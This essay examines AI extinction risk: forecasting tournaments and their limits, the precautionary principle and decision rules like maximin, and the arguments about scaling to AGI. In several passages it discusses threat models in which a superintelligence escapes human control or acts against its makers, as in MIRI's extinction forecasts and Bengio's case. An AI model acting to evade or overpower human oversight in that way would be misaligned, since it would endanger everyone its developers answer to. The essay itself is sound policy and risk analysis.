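This claim is too strong. F and G need so many forecasts largely because they answer different questions, so the effects of chance on their scores don't cancel out. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. A simpler test is to count how many of the forecast events happen. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three to happen, and if none does, the forecasts were probably too high. A forecasting organisation could run this test, but it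 still wouldn't know whether skill with 300 other rare events carries over to AI. The lack of a reference class for AI is therefore a more serious obstacle than the number of forecasts needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of the range. They clarify in a note that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who considers one in a million and 2 percent equally plausible should therefore report about 1 percent. This hardly distorts the estimate, because the average is also the right figure for a cost-benefit calculation.

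### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on forecasts of up to about two years. They forecast individually, then discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. Long-range forecasts, some reaching to 2100, could not be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict one another's answers.

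AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would, by 2100, cause human extinction or reduce the world population below 5,000. The median estimate was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1 percent or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more when no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that even skilled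 forecasters have a limited ability to predict unprecedented events.

The experts' 3 percent estimate may not represent the views of AI experts in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Concern about AI extinction is common in the effective altruism movement. Narayanan and Kapoor think the superforecasters may be biased in the same direction, because the forecasting community also overlaps with that movement.

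The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than the choice of respondents. titotal describes a survey in which the institute asked 912 college graduates similar questions. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. The institute later gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. This is a strong reason to ignore surveys that ask the public for a percentage, though experts and superforecasters, who think about probabilities more often, may be harder to sway.

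### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had done so by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
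|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

There is little evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. The same general improvement in language models lies behind all four of these results, so they amount to little more than one surprise. On climate technology the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts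 by more. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though the institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour such rules. Forecasters' short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction risk.

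The errors on AI undermine one reason for low estimates, the belief that AGI is far away. A survey after the tournament shows roughly how much that belief mattered. Among the 78 superforecasters who responded, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225 percent. When asked to assume that AGI arrived by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. The small group of AI experts who responded went from 2 to 6 percent. The comparison is rough because the second question covered extinction from any cause. Still, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise the estimate only about fourfold and remain well below the experts.

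Most of the remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do once it existed, which mathematics test scores cannot settle. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. This question also concerns the arrival of AGI rather than its dangers.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

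Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about politics. A government that restricts people must be able to justify the restriction to them, whereas someone betting on the Kentucky Derby needs no reasons. In a liberal democracy, Narayanan and Kapoor say, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative danger, and they don't have to accept a forecaster's hunch as justification.

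They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They do not examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because nobody is using low estimates to justify limits on freedom. They think governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. They also warn against multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, which they compare to Pascal's wager.

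Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because these are neither unique nor very rare. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but not the label, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They write that if they thought real AGI was that likely, they would support making a safe transition to it a global priority. Their position therefore depends on doubts about scaling as well as forecasting, and good enough evidence of scaling would change their advice even if nobody could calculate the probability of extinction.

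Their later work keeps the main argument but makes the policy less absolute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They define a speculative risk as one that might turn out to be zero, and further research could settle whether it is. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists gathering evidence and monitoring risks among the policies they recommend. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that speculative risks can be set apart in this way and given low priority. The objection is a good one, because an asteroid whose orbit has not yet been measured well is speculative in the same sense, and astronomers watch it more closely for that reason.

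By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that an intervention needs stronger justification the more it relies on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think voluntary testing of models before release needs fairly little justification, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. They oppose trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, mainly because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather spend on resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

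These measures would be useful whatever the risk of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor required in their 2024 essay. But the 2026 essay is about people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Better software security might slow down a superintelligence acting against its makers, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not show that it would be enough.

### The case for rough numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still make an estimate, only a vaguer one. Readers interpret words like "unlikely" and "negligible" very differently. People can also disagree about whether a given number is high or low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15 percent. But her listeners could tell from the number how far they disagreed with her, which the word "optimist"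 alone would not have shown.

Numerical estimates can also help people find out why they disagree, even if the estimates are inaccurate. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at one in 100,000 and would raise it to one in 2,000 if an AI-assisted attack shut down a national power grid for a day. Someone who starts at 10 percent might barely change their estimate after the same attack, because they had expected it. Both then know of an event that is relevant to their disagreement, and a government could watch for it.

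A forecast that changes over time can be informative too. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's estimate was 34 percent by 15 December and 45 percent by 28 January, then jumped to 70 percent on 11 February. Two days before that jump, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The forecast was a success, but troop movements and diplomacy had provided new evidence every week. In the tournament, hardly anyone changed their view of the risk of extinction from AI over a period of months.

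Rough estimates are therefore useful for discussion, monitoring and finding warning signs, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute little of this. But their usefulness for those purposes does not show that a median estimate of 3 percent can justify a law.

### What unreliable estimates leave open

Unreliable estimates are not evidence that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly respect this, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is itself a judgement about the odds, and their 2024 essay leaves its defence to later work. One reader commented under the essay that policies which help even if the risk is negligible should also help if it is high. A policy can meet the first condition and still be far too weak if the risk is high.

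They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable principle about coercion. But it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is, and it doesn't cover spending on research, which restricts nobody's freedom beyond the taxes that pay for it. It also makes leaving AI alone the neutral choice. If the danger is real, that choice exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and they could ask for a justification too.

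A person can also have grounds for a range without knowing the precise number. In titotal's example, most people do not know the population of Tanzania, but they know that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion. A probability has no such natural limit at the low end, and not knowing the answer doesn't create one. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, out of modesty, gives a 5 percent chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next fifty years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Not knowing the risk from AI is an equally bad reason to put it at a few percent or more.

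Some decisions need a narrower range of estimates than others. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, at a million dollars per life, gives a loss *L* of $8,000 trillion. A research programme that cost $1 billion and removed a hundredth of the risk would then pass the test *p* × *r* × *L* > *c* if the probability of extinction were above 1 in 80,000. Both medians from the tournament are more than 300 times that, so the programme passes whichever group is right. A restriction that cost $10 trillion and removed a tenth of the risk would need a probability above 1.25 percent, so it would pass on the experts' estimate of 3 percent but fail on the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

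The graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million would rule out even the research programme, so the case for the programme still needs some reason to think the risk is above 1 in 80,000. Someone who gives AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving this century, but puts the risk below that threshold, must hold that AGI would have less than a 1-in-8,000 chance of causing extinction. That would take strong evidence that people can control such systems, and no reference class or theory provides it. The same lack of evidence makes it hard to defend any particular figure for *r*, the share of the risk that a policy would remove. An error in *r* could defeat the case for the $10 trillion restriction even if everyone accepted the experts' 3 percent.

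## The view that high stakes justify action under uncertainty

Many people who worry about AGI accept that nobody has shown that AI will scale or can measure the risk of extinction precisely. They argue that governments and researchers should act anyway, because so much is at stake. One argument for this is based on the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so it needs at least a rough probability. The other is the precautionary principle, which its defenders intend for cases where nobody can estimate the probability. People often use both arguments at once, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

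### Expected lives saved

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he does not know how worried he ought to be, but that the stakes are so high that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1 percent, he writes, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Until recently he worried more about climate change. He explains that his uncertainty is why he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up the institute after receiving a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announcing a move from mathematical research to AI safety.

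The figure of eight million lives comes from multiplying a world population of about 8.2 billion by 0.001, so the risk has to fall by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 3 percent to 2.9 percent. In the test *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, this cut is *p* × *r*, which cannot exceed *p*. If the risk is 3 percent, as the tournament's AI experts estimate, mathematicians would have to remove a thirtieth of it to save eight million lives in expectation. If it is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimate, they would have to remove more than a quarter. If it is one in a million, as a sceptic might estimate, removing all of it would save only about 8,000 lives in expectation.

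Gowers's calculation assumes that the risk is at least 0.1 percent and that mathematicians can do something about it. He introduces the second assumption with an "if", and Tsimerman concedes that a treaty to slow AI development would probably achieve far more. Still, a few dozen mathematicians is a very small commitment, and even a hundredth of Gowers's figure would be 82,000 lives.

A more modest version of the argument needs only a 1 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within five years. A reasonable person should allow at least that chance, because nothing in principle prevents people from building it and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive its arrival either, even if AI improved without sudden jumps, because people might gradually lose control of their affairs. A 1 percent chance of a technology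 that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk that people should not neglect, so it warrants urgent research and precautionary measures.

Sceptics reply that 1 percent is far too high a starting point. Superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the probability for a particular decade should start well below 1 percent and rise only with evidence about that decade. They see no such evidence in the progress of language models, which cannot identify the abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently.

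But the average decade is a poor guide to this one, because superintelligence is more likely to arrive when AI is improving surprisingly fast and a fair number of experts think it possible than when neither is true. Fast progress does not show that superintelligence is near, and a sceptic might cite Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 annotated a description of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. Computing must have seemed to be advancing very quickly, yet the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, was a century away. Lovelace could have been 99 percent sure of a long delay, however, and still have given rapid success a 1 percent chance. The case for rapid success is also somewhat stronger today, because AI already does some of the work that AGI would have to do, whereas nobody built the Analytical Engine.

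A larger weakness is that superintelligence might not cause extinction, so a 1 percent chance of superintelligence implies a smaller chance of extinction. If superintelligence had a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone, the overall probability would be 1 in 2,000. That is far above the 1 in 80,000 that would justify the $1 billion research programme in the earlier example. But the $10 trillion restriction would need a probability above 1.25 percent, so a 1 percent chance of superintelligence would not justify it even if superintelligence were certain to be fatal. The modest argument therefore supports research and cheap precautions, but the case for expensive precautions requires an argument for a higher probability.

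Some sceptics oppose funding even the research. They share Littman's doubts about studying a technology that does not exist, and add that companies, governments and universities already fund plenty of safety research. Both objections dispute the value of *r*. They would be good reasons not to fund a programme that could not reduce the danger, however probable superintelligence was.

### Precaution without probabilities

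If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, nobody can calculate an expected value either, but the precautionary principle does not require one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that decision theorists distinguish risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities. Standard methods work well for risk, and the precautionary principle is one proposal for handling uncertainty. The principle is also a response to past regulators, who often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, until scientists had proved the connection. By then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

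The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle concerns environmental damage, but applied to AGI, it would rule out doing nothing on the grounds that nobody has proved that AI will scale. A government could still reject a particular measure because it would not work or a cheaper one would work as well.

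The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, but his paper *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) calls weak versions like this one quite sensible. Elsewhere he objects that they are trivial because everybody already complies with them, but some participants in the debate over AI do not. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites the Chamber of Progress, which complained that California's SB 1047 would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". It also cites the law professor John McGinnis, who would postpone regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. The Rio principle forbids postponement on grounds of uncertainty alone, though it does not address McGinnis's other arguments, such as the benefits of AI.

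### Who has to prove what

Stronger versions shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry out the dangerous activity. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a statement to this effect at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They hold that if an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to the public worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. Their concern is "ruin", the total failure of a system, and they judge that genetically modified crops carry this risk but nuclear energy does not. An existential threat is ruin by definition, so their rule would prohibit AGI on mere suspicion, and their judgment on crops suggests that little suspicion might be enough.

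*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies a milder form of the rule to AGI. It argues that evolution provides no clear evidence that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, and that proponents of AGI should therefore have to show that its risks are manageable. It describes this as assigning the burden of proof, not as an absolute prohibition.

Requiring developers to prove that superintelligence is safe may be hard to distinguish in practice from prohibiting its development. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that some 68,000 people signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* in late 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably. The standard of proof matters more than who has to meet it. No developer can currently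 show that a superintelligence would stay under control, so a standard this high would stop development until researchers found a way to show it. A lower standard, such as passing specified tests, would let development continue but might miss the danger.

Putting at least part of the burden of proof on developers gives them an incentive to find out whether their systems are safe, whereas under a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" they may prefer not to look. Developers also hold most of the relevant information. Some legal scholars would split the burden by requiring opponents to offer some evidence of serious harm before developers have to answer it. That seems fairer to both sides than Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, which puts the whole burden on those who want restrictions, or Taleb and colleagues' rule, under which a suspicion of harm is enough.

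### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some philosophers turn precaution into a decision rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is much too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, even if the second had only a one in a hundred chance of yielding 5.

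In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed using maximin only under four conditions:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

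If all four conditions hold for AGI, Gardiner's principle requires people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which would presumably mean not building AGI until they know how to control it.

The first condition is fairly easy to accept, since even the AI experts in the forecasting tournament disagreed widely. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that unknown probabilities don't call for a special rule, because people can treat all outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected value as usual. For AGI this gives absurd results. Someone who lists two outcomes, survival and extinction, gets a 50 percent chance of extinction, while someone who divides survival into three kinds gets 25 percent.

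People who call AGI speculative and people who fear it mainly disagree about whether extinction is a realistic outcome. The standard for calling it realistic need not be high. The philosopher David Resnik asks only for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based for instance on precedent, analogy or consistency with existing knowledge, and allows that a plausible threat may be very unlikely. Scaling to AGI meets that standard, because many organisations are working on it with some success and no known law of nature forbids it. Turing's example of pigs or rats superseding humanity does not meet it, because nothing comparable supports it.

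The step from AGI to extinction has less support. The condition holds on Resnik's standard, but someone who demands a detailed pathway, including an explanation of why every safeguard fails, can reasonably say that it does not yet hold.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Without AGI, people keep roughly what they have now, and many of them want much more. For someone dying of a disease that AGI might cure, only the gains above that minimum matter. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein grants that maximin is tempting for threats such as those from AI, but he finds it seriously flawed when removing the worst case would impose high costs, create new uncertain risks, or eliminate large benefits or potential "miracles". Restrictions on AGI could do all three.

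The economist Jonathan Aldred defends the condition by suggesting that people care little for the extra gains when the bad outcome is so terrible that no gain could make up for it. Many people would agree that no gain could make up for extinction, but they might still accept some small chances of it in return for a benefit. A person who never did could hardly support any powerful new technology. The condition is easier to meet for a delay than for a permanent ban, because a delay gives up only the benefits that AGI would have brought in the meantime.

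The values below are invented, but they show what maximin would take into account and what it would ignore.

| | AGI would be safe | AGI would be deadly | AGI is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | 100 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Hold back until control is solved | 70 | −10 | −10 |

The worst outcome is −1,000 for building and −10 for holding back, so maximin favours holding back. It would still favour holding back if safe AGI were worth a million instead of 100, which is why Gardiner needs the second condition. An alternative rule, minimax regret, does count lost benefits. It measures how far each option falls short of the best option in each column, then selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 990 for building and 30 for holding back, so this rule also favours holding back. It would favour building only if delay sacrificed benefits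 worth more than 990.

Both results assume that holding back works. Suppose one country holds back and others build a deadly AGI anyway. The score for holding back in the middle column then falls from −10 to −1,010, and both rules favour building. Gardiner's conditions require a guaranteed minimum, which no single country or company can provide. His principle is therefore better suited to the world as a whole, or to an enforceable treaty, than to any one developer.

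Gardiner thought his conditions captured what people generally mean when they call for precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this, using practices from navigation to argue that precautions come in many kinds that don't fit on a single scale from weak to strong. This applies well to AI, where precautions include testing models before release, limiting what they can access and planning for an emergency shutdown. A government can adopt any of these without accepting maximin.

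### Margins of safety, options and proportion

Sunstein (2006) proposes a narrower principle of his own in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without justification when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And regulators who cannot assign probabilities are in a different position from regulators who can.

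For AGI, Sunstein's principle would require a margin of safety against extinction, without waiting for proof that AI will scale. It wouldn't require every possible precaution, since he also wants regulators to use the least costly means of reaching their goal. Druzin and colleagues conclude that Sunstein's approach would justify regulating AI now. That is a fair reading of his earlier work, but his later warning about high costs and lost miracles makes his work weaker support for a ban on AGI.

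Sunstein's treatment of irreversible harm may suit AGI better. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AGI, a government might train inspectors, give itself legal power to halt a dangerous project, or require advanced chips to run only approved code. If AI progress stalled, the government would lose only what it had spent on these preparations. This is attractive while scaling is unproven, but the option is worthless if the warning comes too late, and an intelligence explosion that took months might leave no time to use it.

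The philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to say how strong a precaution should be. His version of the precautionary principle is a template: if a threat is serious enough and the evidence for it is good enough, take a certain precaution. People fill in the details subject to two limits, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the same rule must not also condemn the precaution. Efficiency means that people must choose the least costly of the precautions that pass.

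Suppose the rule is to prevent anything that might possibly cause human extinction. It would forbid AGI, but it would also forbid a ban on AGI, because trying to enforce the ban could start a nuclear war. Steel would then raise the standard of evidence just enough to remove the contradiction. A rule limited to threats with a credible scientific case might forbid uncontrolled AGI but allow a treaty. Efficiency would then favour research and monitoring over a treaty, but only if they were enough to keep people safe.

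The economist Alan Randall adds that a precaution needs less evidence behind it if it will itself produce evidence. This favours monitoring AI research.

### Bengio's case for precaution

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international AI safety report, makes one of the fullest arguments for applying the principle to AI. He starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend. Because the case for danger is plausible and the stakes are so high, he thinks people should have very strong evidence before they conclude there is nothing to worry about. He finds that the arguments for not worrying fall far short of that standard. Many of them, in his view, are intuitions from people who feel sure there is no danger but offer no convincing chain of reasoning.

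When he wrote, Bengio thought AI progress might continue or might stall and leave AGI decades away. But nobody can rule out that some addition to present methods will be enough to reach AGI, and laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. He recommends much more research on controlling AI, together with regulation and treaties, even if progress slows as a result. He would rather wait a bit longer for a cure for cancer than have AI bring medical breakthroughs that doubled life expectancy but carried a risk that everyone would die.

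Bengio also answers the charge that this argument is Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even a negligible probability decisive. He points out that the probability is not negligible, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. His argument does not need an infinite loss either.

Bengio uses both arguments here. If the 5 percent estimate is reliable, people can calculate an expected value and hardly need a precautionary principle, but if it is unreliable, it can't show that the probability is high enough to distinguish his argument from Pascal's wager. Bengio partly anticipates this problem, since he trusts such surveys only "to some extent" and agrees that they cannot drive policy alone. He is best understood as using the survey to show that informed people consider the threat realistic,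 which is Gardiner's fourth condition, and relying on precaution for the rest. This is a good argument for research and for building institutions early. It is less helpful for deciding how much delay to accept, because that depends on how large the risk is and how far delay would reduce it.

### Does international law already require action?

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution against AGI is already a legal duty. They hold that the precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties to public health and hazardous technology and is now a general principle of international law. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. They conclude that states must regulate without waiting for scientific certainty, since many experts warn that AI could do irreversible harm.

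Several rulings support parts of this view, since under them a danger need not be certain or immediate to create a duty. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring contractors on the deep seabed must take precautions even when the evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the United Nations Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. The committee also holds that a state can violate the right to life even if the threat never kills anyone.

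Other rulings give this argument less support. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not automatically reverse the burden of proof. The European Court of Human Rights, in a case about police protection, required "a real and immediate risk" to a person's life. Some scholars also confine the principle to the environment. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and concede that the exact duties remain unclear.

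None of these rulings concerned AI, and most of them involved an activity or hazard that already existed. A court that doubted whether anyone could build AGI could easily distinguish it from seabed mining or rising seas. The rulings better support a duty to investigate and share information than a duty to restrict development. In 2001, for example, the law of the sea tribunal ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant.

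On a weaker reading of the law, precaution permits states to act but does not oblige them to. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion that is qualified and respected. A country that blocked imports of dangerous AI systems might use the same defence even if most scientists thought AGI was remote.

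Druzin and colleagues also distinguish cost-effectiveness, which the Rio Declaration requires, from cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure achieves a given goal at the lowest cost, while cost-benefit analysis is used to judge whether the goal is worth its cost. So under the Rio principle, a government can't reject every precaution merely because the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is not. But the distinction doesn't settle how much safety to aim for, and most of the cost of restricting AGI would come from that choice.

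### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophe, but he thinks strong, general versions of the precautionary principle are self-defeating. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he calls the strong version "literally paralyzing" because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between, all of which create some risk to health or the environment. A rule against anything that might do serious harm would forbid both building AGI and banning it. Building it might cause human extinction, while a ban might leave millions of people to die of curable diseases, or drive the work underground or abroad.

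Sunstein argues that people still feel the principle points in a clear direction because they fear losses more than they value equal gains, and because they wrongly assume that nature is benign. A disaster from a new technology is therefore more vivid to them than the harm the technology would have prevented.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the version Sunstein attacks. Randall points out that Sunstein's objection assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of action and inaction are about equal. Neither assumption holds for a principle that applies only to existential threats. Deaths from disease during a delay would be a terrible loss, but they would not end humanity or its prospects, so the principle would forbid uncontrolled AGI without forbidding the delay.

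This reply works only if the delay carries no realistic existential risk of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI would probably make extinction more likely. A well-controlled AGI might also prevent a pandemic or war that would otherwise destroy civilisation. If both courses could end in extinction, a government has to judge which is more likely to, and the precautionary principle was supposed to work without such judgements. Its defenders could answer that the case for danger from AGI is more detailed than the case for danger from delay. They may be right, but they would then be relying on a comparison of evidence rather than on the principle.

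Steel replies with historical evidence. He examined cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that in many of them governments had not regulated at all. Where they had, the rules were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. Long delays that led to serious harm were much easier to find. Steel concludes that governments are biased towards delay and that precaution helps to correct this. The record supports modest precautions against AGI, since they too would be easy to reverse. It is of little help in judging a worldwide halt to AGI research, which would be far more expensive than such limited rules.

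The paralysis is also less severe when there are more than two options. A government that must either ban AGI or let companies build it unsupervised faces serious risks both ways. Monitoring, emergency powers and research on controlling AI are much less likely than either to cause a catastrophe, although some safety research could also speed up AI. Bengio suggests that rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate on safety research, especially if it does not make AI more capable, since neither would want the other to lose control of an AGI.

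## The view that scaling to AGI is the likely outcome

Some people who fear AGI base their concern on a forecast that AI companies will succeed in building it, so they see little need for a precautionary rule. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of being built this century, and a 5 percent chance of causing extinction if it is, puts the overall risk at 2.5 percent. That is twice the 1.25 percent needed to justify the $10 trillion restriction in the earlier example. The calculation involves no tiny probabilities, but it requires good evidence that AI will scale.

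### Who expects AGI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, takes the most alarming position. In *The Problem*, published in February 2025, its researchers write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively.

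MIRI expects AI to pass human level mainly because computers have usually surpassed people at a task soon after learning to do it. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Developers can also enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most human work lacks. A commenter on the version of *The Problem* posted to the forum LessWrong also suggested that AI might roughly match people at broad skills for several years before far surpassing them.

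Google DeepMind's safety researchers plan for a similar future but make weaker claims about it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human level under the current paradigm, "broadly interpreted". They are preparing for AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. Because they are unsure of the date, they focus on safety measures that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. They also assume that AI's abilities will not jump without large increases in computing power or research effort. If so, they could test each measure on weaker systems first.

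Shah and colleagues call AGI "plausible by 2030", which is a weaker claim than "likely", and they describe their approach as precautionary. Their position is closer to Bengio's than to MIRI's. The case that AGI is likely has to rest on trends in AI itself.

### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. The model's average prediction error is its loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the computing power used in training:

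*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α, with α ≈ 0.05

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power and *C*₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the computing power, or about a million times as much. Some of the trends Kaplan and colleagues measured held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

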